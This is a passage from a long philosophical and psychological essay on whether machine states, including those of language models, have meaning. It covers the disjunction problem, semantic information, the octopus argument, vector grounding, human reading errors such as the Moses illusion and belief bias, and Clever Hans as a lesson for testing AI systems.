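H might mean whatever reliably causes it. Fires cause smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, and H might carry information about orders in the same way. An engineer could check whether it does by showing the robot thousands of notes and recording when H comes on.

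Suppose H also comes on when the robot sees a smudged "Shop" in poor light. This should count as a mistake. But smudged "Shop" notes in poor light cause H as reliably as real orders do, so if a state means whatever reliably causes it, H means "order to stop or smudged 'Shop' in poor light", and the robot has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out every other mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because each apparent mistake adds another "or" to the meaning.

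Dretske argued early on that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, when conditions are good enough to rule out errors. Robert Cummins, in the book chapter *Covariance III*, replies that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so there may be no such period.

Fodor proposed a more ingenious solution, *asymmetric dependence*. Smudged "Shop" notes trigger H only because they look like "Stop" notes. If "Stop" notes didn't trigger H, the smudged ones wouldn't either. But with a better camera, the robot could learn to tell the two apart and still respond to "Stop". So the mistake depends on the correct response, but not vice versa.

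In the preceding chapter, *Covariance II*, Cummins answers Fodor with a story about a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice have become so rare that the children practise catching shrews instead. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognize one. A mouse would trigger the same internal state in her as a shrew does only because she trained on shrews, yet the tribe trains children on shrews only because it wants mice. Neither connection is more basic, so by Fodor's rule her state should mean "mouse or shrew". Cummins thinks it means "mouse", because only a mouse will do for the potion. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this reply rather ad hoc. A robot that learned from mock orders in a simulator before it met any real ones would be in much the same position as Broomhilda.

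The reading robot also raises a worse problem. H correlates with orders to stop, however people word them, only because the robot recognizes words, takes account of "not" and works out who a note is meant for. Those abilities seem to require states that already mean something. Fodor says his theory needs only the reliable connection, whatever mechanism produces it. That may be enough to identify what H is about. But Cummins is right that it doesn't explain how states first get their meaning, because in a system this complicated the reliable connection depends on meaning.

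### What the state is for

If somebody fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge reads "full". The reading is wrong because the gauge's function is to show how much fuel there is, even when it fails to do so. Dretske used the idea of a function in 1986 to explain how a system's states can be wrong, though it can be hard to say what a function is.

His example was a marine bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so bacteria that swim along it reach the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. Their southern relatives have reversed magnets, so one moved to the North Atlantic would swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. Its magnets may have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was. But perhaps their function was only to indicate the magnetic field, in which case they worked properly.

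Dretske saw no good reason to prefer the more ambitious description for something this simple. He then imagined an organism that also had a temperature sensor, since surface water is usually warmer. Either the magnets or the sensor could trigger the same state. If the organism could also learn to use new cues, the cues would have nothing in common except being signs of oxygen-free water. This reasoning favours the reading robot over the letter-matcher. H responds to English and French, and could come to respond to a raised hand or a whistle. The only thing these signals have in common is the instruction they convey to the robot.

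Ruth Millikan's theory focuses on whatever uses the state. When a honeybee dances, other bees fly off in the direction that corresponds to the dance's orientation. Bees have kept doing this for generations because they found flowers in that direction often enough. According to Millikan, the dance therefore means that flowers are in that direction. The flight also goes well only if no predators are waiting, but she treats the absence of predators as a background condition, because finding flowers made the response to the dance worth having.

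Natural selection did not shape the reading robot, but Nicholas Shea allows learning to supply the history a state needs to have meaning. He also requires the system to use the information the state carries, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Smoke can represent fire for a robot that uses it to find fires, but not for one that only gets covered in soot. On this account, H means "order to stop" if training kept the link between H and the brakes because H indicated such orders.

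The hardest case for these theories is a frog that snaps its tongue at small dark spots. Natural selection favoured this because the spots were usually flies, so the history doesn't settle whether the frog's visual state means "fly", "food" or "small dark spot". Ken Aizawa raises this difficulty in the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about theories of this kind. Frances Egan adds that a history involving cows also involves undetached parts of cows. One reply is that the most natural explanation of how the state evolved mentions whole objects. That seems a good answer about cow parts but a poor one about the frog, because a biologist could quite naturally mention dark spots.

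The reading robot has this problem because of its training. The trainers scored braking as correct for every note that ordered it to stop, so H could mean either that the note orders a stop or that the trainers would score braking as correct.

### A coin-accepting machine in Panama

Selection can also change what a state means without touching the state. Dennett's American drinks machine, which moves to Panama, goes into the same state whenever a disc of the right size, weight and metal drops into it. Call this state Q. Whether Q is correct depends on where the machine is working:

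| Disc that triggers Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | mistake |
| Panamanian quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
| Worthless slug | mistake | mistake |

For Dennett, what the machine's state means in Panama depends on whether someone has chosen it for its new job, not on the move alone. If a Panamanian owner picked it for that job, even the first quarter-balboa it accepts counts as a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first Q means nothing, and its states gain meaning only when somebody sees that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

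Fodor, Searle and Dretske could accept all of this, because they think a drinks machine has only derived meaning. They disagree with Dennett about people. He imagines transporting a man called Jones to a planet of "schmorses", animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, he may wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse. Believers in original meaning think there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thinks that human thoughts get their meaning the same way Q does, by being useful for something, and that there need not be any deeper fact about what they mean.

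The machine is a convincing example of how the same mechanism can mean different things in different places. It is less convincing as a model of Jones. If somebody told him about the schmorses, he could admit his mistake, wonder how he had got there and look more closely at the next one, whereas the machine's state Q leads only to a drink. This difference is large, but it may only require Jones's state to have many more connections with other states. It doesn't require him to have a kind of meaning that machines could never have.

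### What follows from the state

Another answer, based on those connections, is that a state gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. Brandom's account of the stickers in the attic is an example. On this view, H means "order to stop" because of what the robot can work out from it, such as that its delivery will be late. This answer works best for logical words such as "and".

Inference works less well as a source of meaning for "left" and "right". Suppose a robot has one state for each and knows only how the warehouse aisles are laid out. If the shelf is to the left of the door, it can infer that the door is to the right of the shelf. It can make the same inference with "left" and "right" swapped, so the two states play mirror-image roles in its reasoning. Someone who could see only the robot's inferences could not tell which state meant "left". Watching the wheels would show which one,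 because that state makes the robot turn left, but turning is not an inference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general objection that any number of networks could be equally coherent. Something other than coherence has to explain why a system has a network that fits our world.

### What the community means by the word

Most people who talk about uranium have never been near any. They learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who worked with the metal, so they can talk about uranium while knowing hardly anything about it. H might get its meaning in a similar way, by being the robot's state for a word that already means something to the warehouse staff.

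But the letter-matcher responds to the same word on the same notes, and it would be odd to say that this makes its brake circuit mean "order to stop". A system must do more than respond to the word to belong to the community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, who helped develop this view of reference, thought speakers must intend to use a word as the people they learned it from do. If he is right, the robot needs an intention, which is itself a state with a meaning. In that case, the community can explain how meaning spreads between speakers, but not how a system first comes to have any.

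### What the system would lose

The physicists Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to measure meaning in bits. They define *semantic information* as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to keep existing. To measure it, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and see whether the system lasts as well as before.

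The calculation uses two quantities. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing the system's state X reduces uncertainty about the environment's state Y. The *viability* V stands for how well the system keeps itself going. Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually calculate it as

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of the period. V is high when the system stays within a few of its possible states. This suits living things, because hardly any of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium.

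A partial scrambling makes the system unable to distinguish certain states of the environment. The amount of semantic information is the smallest I(X; Y) that such a scrambling can leave without changing V.

Scrambling has little effect on rocks. Rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble within a year, and the same presumably goes for the cardboard box in the warehouse. But a bird that remembers where it hid its food would suffer badly if it were moved to another forest.

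In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, at place 3. Food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent knows where the food is and moves towards it. It eats once it is within one place of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Since the five places are equally likely, the agent has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about where the food is.

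Some of that information makes no difference. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't need to know which of the three it is. Merging them leaves three possibilities, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits.

About 59% of the agent's information is therefore semantic. Scrambling that part too would send the agent toward a random place. It would still eat whenever the food was at 2, 3 or 4, but when the food was at 1 or 5, it would set off in the right direction only two times in five. It would find food in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76% of cases instead of all of them. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) found the same pattern in a more realistic foraging simulation, where some of the correlations could be removed without affecting survival.

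Unlike Millikan's theory, this one does not depend on a system's history. An exact duplicate of a trained rat, assembled this morning, would have as much semantic information as the original. The theory also allows for error, because information can harm a system that uses it badly, such as a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

This measure gives awkward results for a machine that doesn't maintain itself, such as the reading robot, which people charge and repair. If somebody scrambled the link between H and orders to stop, the robot would halt at the wrong times, but after an hour it would probably be in as good condition as before. H would therefore carry almost no semantic information over that hour, even if the robot normally followed orders well. Over a year H might carry more, because the owner would scrap a disobedient robot, or a forklift might hit it. The same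 goes for a language model. Its weights can sit on a disk for months without using any information about the world, though the company may eventually delete a model that gets too many facts wrong.

So the result depends on the period and on the boundary between the system and its environment, both of which the scientist normally chooses. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes viability as emerging from the system's own dynamics, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function too, although it may be possible in principle to derive it objectively.

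The measure explains well why a bar that stops delivering food matters to a rat, while counterfeit coins don't matter to a coin sorter. But it is too narrow to be a general theory of meaning, because a person's belief about when Rome was founded is clearly about Rome, even though scrambling it would not shorten their life. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) generalizes the measure so that survival is no longer central, but this loses what set the rat apart from the coin sorter.

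Dennett (2020), in *Comment on "Thinking about Semantic Information"*, doubts that anyone can usefully measure meaning in units. He imagines a wagon with spoked wheels, the first ever seen in the area, rolling through a town thousands of years ago. Light from the wheels reaches the eyes of a dog, a donkey, a slightly drunk fisherman and a clever boy. Only the boy gets the idea of a spoked wheel, and he eventually makes one. A scientist might measure the signals in all four pairs of eyes, but could infer very little from the number of bits about what the boy had learned.

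### The octopus and the language model

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone. Two castaways on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus has access only to the words. They predicted that it would fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult.

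That prediction has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. They therefore discuss a stronger version, in which the castaways might never notice the difference. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only because the castaways read them as English. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

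Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning lies largely in the relations between concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a quark, and people know such things mostly by how they relate to other things, which a model can learn from text. This argument is convincing for "prime number", but for "coconut" it runs into the same difficulty as it does for "left" and "right".

An experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe suggests that the difficulty may be smaller in practice than in principle. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models small grid worlds made of text characters, with a few examples of which position counted as "left" or "north". The largest model, GPT-3, could extend the examples to directions and grids it had not seen, even when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole world. GPT-3 had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, and needed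 only a few examples to match them to positions in the grid. But the rotated worlds also illustrate the philosophical objection, since the same relations fit more than one world.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen looked instead to the speech community for the source of reference. "Peano" refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano because of how people have used the name, and a model that belongs to the community of English speakers can refer to him too. It is difficult to settle whether a model does belong, and if Kripke is right that speakers need an intention, copying patterns isn't enough to qualify the octopus.

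In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that theories like Kripke's are modelled too closely on human beings and need to become more abstract before being applied to machines. Their example is an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The calculations don't explain this, because the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever appeal to SmartCredit's causal history. Programmers trained it to match scores that human credit assessors had given in millions of old cases, so its scores are about what the assessors' scores were about.

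Meaning can depend on other people in two ways. A child learns the word "uranium" from adults, and afterwards the child's thoughts are about uranium whether or not anybody interprets them. A printed page needs a reader to interpret it every time. A language model could have got its meanings from the community as the child did, so the fact that they came from people doesn't settle whether they still depend on people's interpretation. This bears on the objection that a model's meaning is merely derived. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes language models' reference, if it exists, as derivative, but that description could fit either kind of dependence.

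### The vector grounding problem

A language model processes vectors where older programs processed symbols, but vectors can still be linked only to other vectors, just as a Chinese dictionary explains words only with more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to sensory states, to other words and to stored facts. Only *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing it is about, solves the problem, because the others connect representations to more representations.

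In a blog post about their finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to have meaning. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries that information. Text meets the first condition indirectly, since people write about rain partly because it rains.

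Further training can meet the second. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and train another network to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model so that this network scores its answers highly. A state that carries correct information about rain helps the model give true answers about rain, so the adjustments tend to preserve it.

This is the most promising of the replies to the octopus argument, because it explains how a model could be wrong by a standard other than its readers' interpretation. But it has the same problem as the frog example, because people rank answers according to what they believe. A rater who thinks that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will prefer the answer that agrees. So a state may have survived because it indicates facts about the Great Wall, or because it indicates what raters think about it.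 The two differ less often when the model writes code and a computer checks whether it works, although even then the state might only indicate which code passes the tests.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, raised another difficulty. Engineers also tune a heating system's controller until it behaves as they want, and nobody thinks the controller grasps anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept that it represents the temperature, because they don't claim that referential grounding amounts to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding then gains us. Grounding does gain us something, because a state about rain can be wrong about rain. But a grounded state in a system that can do almost nothing with it may be no more impressive than Q.

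### What people's ratings add

Text carries more information about some aspects of the world than about others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience it through each of the senses, and how much they use the hands, feet and other parts of the body in dealing with it. The models agreed with people most closely on features that have little to do with the body, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision.

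We would expect this pattern if people rarely write about what they do with their feet. But it doesn't settle whether the models' words refer to anything. Someone born without a sense of smell might give unusual ratings for "coffee" and still be talking about coffee. The models were also from GPT-4's generation, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Models that see and move

Language models now commonly take in images as well as text, as if the octopus could see the island. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that adding images is not enough by itself to give a model's states meaning. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a ball and the movements of a kick, but it would have only recordings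 of other people's dealings with the world, much as a language model has only text. The recordings would contain far more information about footballs than text does, but that is a difference of degree, and the network would still need the right history of selection.

Engineers can also attach an already trained language model to a robot, so that the model translates an order such as "Pick up the hamburger" into commands for the robot's limbs. Such a robot connects words with movements, whereas the man who had memorized Searle's rules could not use his Chinese symbols to pick anything up.

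On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, attaching a robot body to a finished model doesn't give the model's words their meaning, because it doesn't change why training selected the model's states. If the robot does what people tell it, this is better evidence that those states already carried usable information about objects and movement.

Training a model on a robot's movements is different. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models learn from combinations of pictures, words, and the robot's joint positions and movements. Some of their states survive training because they help to choose actions that work. If the reading robot learned this way, H could control the brakes because it had indicated orders to stop, much as a state of the rat's brain came to control its paws. People would still decide what counted as success, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure would still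 be close to zero over an hour in which the staff kept the robot charged and safe.

Even then, the label on the engineer's diagram might be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a machine's states could have meanings that don't match any human concept, because training may reward distinctions that people never make. H might group orders to stop with wet floors and low batteries, as situations in which braking scores well. The robot would still obey every order to stop, but English and French might have no word for what H means.

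## When people respond to form instead of meaning

People don't always make full use of the meaning of what they read, although critics who say that a machine only matches patterns are usually contrasting it with people. Psychologists study how readers use meaning through tasks in which only the look of a word matters, and through errors that readers can catch only by paying attention to meaning.

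### Capital letters and sentence frames

In 1972 Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart proposed that people remember things better when they process them more deeply, and that processing meaning is deeper than processing looks or sound. *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory* (Craik and Tulving, 1975) reports ten experiments that tested this. In a typical one, a student heard a question, saw a word for a fifth of a second and pressed a key for yes or no. Some questions were about print ("Is the word in capital letters?"), some about rhyme, and some about meaning, such as whether "friend" would fit into "He met a ___ in the street". The student then took an unexpected memory test.

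In the second experiment, 24 students answered 60 of these questions and then looked for the 60 words in a list of 180. When the answer had been yes, they recognized 15% of the words after a question about print and 81% after a question about a sentence. When the answer had been no, they recognized 19% and 49%.

The sentence questions also took longer to answer, so the students might simply have thought about those words for longer. To check, Craik and Tulving compared the slower half of the yes answers about print with the faster half of those about sentences. The print answers had taken more time, yet the students recognized only 17% of the words from those questions, against 73% from the sentence questions. Dubravac et al. note in *Levels of Processing Effects on Memory for Color Object Associations* that many studies have replicated the effect with words, and their own work extends it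 to nonverbal material.

These experiments show that what people do with a word strongly affects what they retain, but not that the students missed the meaning while checking for capitals. In the fourth experiment, Craik and Tulving told 20 students about the memory test in advance. These students presumably took in what every word meant, but they still recalled far more words after the sentence questions. Craik and Tulving therefore suggested that *elaboration* might be a better term than depth, and gave up the idea that shallow tasks involve no meaning. They also saw a danger of circularity, since a psychologist could call anything that people remember well "deeply processed".

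### Naming the ink

The Stroop effect is better evidence that people take in meaning even when they don't need it. In 1935 the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop asked 100 students to name colours as fast as they could. They took about 63 seconds on average to name the colours of 100 squares. When he replaced the squares with colour words in the wrong ink, such as "red" in green, they took about 110 seconds, because reading the words interfered with naming the ink colours.

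This alone doesn't prove that *meaning* slowed them down, because the letters r-e-d might have made them start to say "red" whatever the word means. But in 1964 George Klein found that words associated with colours, such as "lemon" and "sky", slowed people more than words unrelated to colour. That difference is hard to explain by spelling or pronunciation.

If somebody reprogrammed the letter-matching robot to report ink colours, the word "red" wouldn't slow it down. A perfect score on Stroop's task can therefore come from excellent concentration or from not knowing what the words mean.

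### Moses on the Ark

Readers can miss a wrong word in a question even though they take in the meanings of words automatically. Asked how many of each animal Moses took aboard the Ark, most people say "two", though it was Noah in the Bible story. Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this in 1981, even after warning their readers that some questions might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that those readers answered 52.3% of four such questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the facts. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon in a later experiment, readers no longer made the mistake.

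Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether readers notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Every question came with an answer option along the lines of "this question can't be answered". Across four experiments with 914 people in total, participants still fell for between 39% and 53% of the faulty questions. In the second experiment, 200 people later answered direct questions such as which biblical figure had taken the animals. Excluding cases where they didn't know the name reduced the error rate only from 54% to 52%.

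Money helped very little. In the last two experiments, some students could earn up to €12 for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones. They fell for 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions on average, while the others fell for 8.9. The paid students didn't give more correct answers overall, but they chose "don't know" more often.

Readers who confuse Moses with Noah are using meaning, but too coarsely. Both are men in the Old Testament who received commands from God. Matching letters does not explain the mistake, because "Nixon" looks at least as much like "Noah" as "Moses" does. Form does play some part, though, because readers also miss more wrong names when these sound like the right ones.

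People may be more likely to miss the error in a misleading question when the typeface is easy to read. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students the Moses question in either a clear black font or a grey script that was harder to read. Of the 17 students who saw the clear font, 15 answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 who saw the grey script. Another 60 students read a question about Joshua, rather than Jonah, being swallowed in the Bible. With the clear font, 14 of 30 answered "whale" or "fish", compared with 7 of 30 with the harder font.

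The samples were small, and each student saw only one faulty question. In the first experiment, the harder font also reduced correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. The font may have made the students distrust whatever answer came to mind, right or wrong, without helping them understand the question.

### Good-enough reading

Psychologists of language such as Fernanda Ferreira and Kiel Christianson think that lapses like these come from normal reading, in which people often settle for an interpretation that is *good enough* for the purpose at hand. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) describes this theory as involving two parallel processes. One uses quick rules of thumb and the other analyses the sentence more thoroughly, but the quick one often finishes first.

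In a well-known 2001 study, Christianson and his colleagues had people read sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed". By the end, the grammar makes it clear that Anna was dressing herself. Yet when asked whether Anna had dressed the baby, many readers said yes. They generally understood that the baby had spat up, but also kept the interpretation they had formed halfway through the sentence.

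Good-enough reading is usually sensible, because most sentences mean roughly what a reader expects. The letter-matcher's rule also works as long as the staff write only "Stop". But a person who misreads the sentence about Anna can go back and work out what it means, while the letter-matcher has no other way of reading a note.

### Roses, whales and belief bias

In logic problems, people tend to make the opposite mistake and pay attention to meaning that they should ignore. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. Whether the conclusion is in fact true doesn't matter. Consider two arguments:

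- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

The first argument is invalid, because needing water doesn't make something a flower. The second is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. People who accept the first or reject the second because of what they know about roses and whales are showing *belief bias*. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusions were believable.

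Validity depends on an argument's logical form, which differs from the form a letter-matcher responds to. To judge validity, a person has to know what "all" and "therefore" mean but should set aside the meanings of "roses" and "flowers".

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave the same problems to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. In 2023 they recruited 625 people online, and later another 360, mainly for one especially hard task. On the syllogisms, which are arguments like the two above, people and all five models were more accurate when a valid conclusion was believable or an invalid one was unbelievable.

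Peter Wason devised a hard puzzle in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, somebody must turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, but most people choose D and 3. The puzzle becomes much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

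Overall, Lampinen and colleagues' participants did no better than chance on Wason's puzzle. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on it, beat chance only when the rule was realistic. The models generally did better than the people. They too scored higher when the rule was realistic, although the difference was not statistically clear for two of the five models.

A shared pattern of errors doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way. The models might have copied human mistakes from their training text. Or they might have learned to favour believable conclusions because most of what people write is believable, so favouring them helps predict text. But the results do weaken the argument that a system swayed by content isn't reasoning, because by that standard most people aren't reasoning either.

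### Newer models and a misleading gap

Later models have made this comparison largely out of date. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of which used invented words such as "blargs". Gemini 2.5 Flash judged validity correctly 99.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher when a conclusion's believability matched its validity than when the two conflicted. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the gap was 46.9 points.

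Llama 3.2 3B's apparently large belief bias may come mostly from a tendency to reject arguments regardless of their content, much as the cardboard box does the same thing every time. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of invented words as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 arguments for which belief and logic agreed were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 for which they conflicted. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would therefore be right on 78% of the first group and 26% of the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected most of the arguments, including about 84% of the valid ones.

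Poddar and colleagues asked the models about validity, then also scored the same answers as if they had been about plausibility. The best models scored only about 52% on plausibility, and Poddar and colleagues also conclude that these models struggle to judge whether a conclusion is plausible. But a model that judged validity perfectly would get 82 of 160 on that measure, or 51%, so a low score is what correct answers should produce.

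A 2026 competition used a better-balanced set of problems. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes it as 960 syllogisms split evenly among four combinations: valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), believability strongly affected the judgments of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, when it worked alone. The model was much more useful when it only translated each argument into a logical formula, which was then judged by a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs by formal rules.

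The theorem prover has no belief bias because it has no beliefs about roses or whales. So a belief-bias score, whether low or high, doesn't prove whether a reasoner understands.

### What human errors mean for the two-part test

Ordinary adults would make mistakes on both halves of the test of meaning-invariance and meaning-sensitivity. The Noah and Moses versions of the question call for different answers, but about half the time people respond to the Moses version as if it were the Noah version, which is a failure of meaning-sensitivity. The argument about roses has the same logical structure as "All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects." For somebody judging validity, the two arguments have the same task-relevant meaning, so accepting the first and rejecting the second is a failure of meaning-invariance.

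These people clearly understand English. Even mathematicians, who certainly know what "if" means, get Wason's puzzle wrong more than half the time when the rule is arbitrary. So a few failures can't show that a machine lacks understanding.

But this doesn't excuse every failure. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment, people marked 6.5 of the 20 faulty questions as unanswerable, but only 0.5 of the 20 sound ones. They missed most of the faults, yet their answers depended on whether there was one. A tester should look for that kind of dependence, and for what causes the errors. Missing "Moses" but catching "Nixon" suggests a rough grasp of the story, while braking for "Stopwatches, aisle 4" suggests a search for the letters "stop". The fairest comparison, here and in other behavioural tests of language models, gives people and machines the same items.

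### When somebody points out the mistake

The evidence on whether people correct themselves is mixed. Defenders of the human standard can reply that people usually do, and someone told that it was Noah will probably agree, because most people already know the story. But people can know the right name without using it to correct an answer.

Beucler and colleagues gave 100 Americans 20 trivia questions, half of them faulty. The participants had five seconds to answer each one while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little capacity for careful thought. Then they saw the question again with no time limit. They answered 20% of the faulty questions correctly at first and 36% after thinking. With a tighter deadline and a harder pattern, another 100 people improved from 13% to 34%.

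In the first experiment, people corrected only about one in five of their initial errors on the faulty questions. But they were selective, changing a right answer to a wrong one in only about 1% of cases. They also seemed to sense that something was wrong. Their confidence averaged 72% in initial wrong answers to faulty questions, compared with 90% in initial right answers to sound ones.

The instructions warned participants that some questions were impossible to answer, but nobody told them which answers they had got wrong. This evidence is therefore about second thoughts and doesn't show what happens when somebody points out an error. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird came closer to testing that with Wason's card puzzle. They showed people that the card they had left out could break the rule, and some still refused to choose it. A wrong name in a familiar story is probably much easier to correct,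 though, than a mistake about "if".

A machine's response to correction can still be useful evidence about it if the tester controls for a tendency to agree with any objection. A system with that tendency will appear to correct all its errors, but it will also abandon its right answers. The tester should therefore challenge both right and wrong answers, then try new cases to see whether the correction carries over. The letter-matcher would fail at the first step, because if somebody held up a note explaining that it shouldn't have braked for "Do not stop", it would find the letters S, T, O, P in the note and brake again.

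## Testing AI systems by varying wording and meaning separately

In the early 1900s, the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans could apparently add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery. *Clever Hans* describes how Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse with questions whose answers nobody present knew.

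Pfungst showed cards with numbers on them to the horse Hans. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each test knowing the answer.

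Tests with large blinders showed that Hans was relying on his eyes. He was right in 89% of the trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he couldn't. Questioners unintentionally leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little, and he stopped.

An earlier set of blinders was too small, so in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted these with the trials in which Hans had seen nobody. By that count, the horse was right about 53% of the time without visual signs, which would have suggested that he didn't need them.

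Hans would also have passed both halves of the test for responding to meaning if his questioner knew the answers. Von Osten would have raised his head at the same tap if he had reworded the sum, and at a different tap if he had changed "plus" to "minus". His head movements followed the meaning because he understood it. Tests of language models therefore have to control for other cues that might give the answer away, as well as vary the wording and the meaning.

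### Misleading and reversed instructions

People usually do a task better when the instructions describe it. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether the same is true of language models. The task was to say whether one text follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" doesn't follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet".

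Webson and Pavlick combined the two texts with more than 30 wordings. Some described the task ("Are we justified in saying that...?"), some were misleading (e.g. a question about whether this was sports news), and some were irrelevant (e.g. a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock). The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. In most tests, they had 4 to 256 solved examples to learn from.

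Webson and Pavlick found that the models learned about as well from irrelevant wordings as from sensible ones. Some misleading wordings also worked about as well, though most models did worse with at least one kind. Scores were generally much lower when the wording was left out altogether, so including it did make a difference.

The solved examples make this less surprising, because a person who has just seen 32 correct answers may also realize that the remark about stock is irrelevant. The results without examples are harder to explain this way. T0++, a model trained on hundreds of written instructions, scored 78% with both "Are we justified in saying" and "Is that grammatically correct?" If it had judged the grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the texts are grammatical. But T0++ was the only model whose scores without examples were significantly better with sensible wordings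 than with each other kind of wording. So its answers did depend on what the instructions meant, but probably much less than a person's would.

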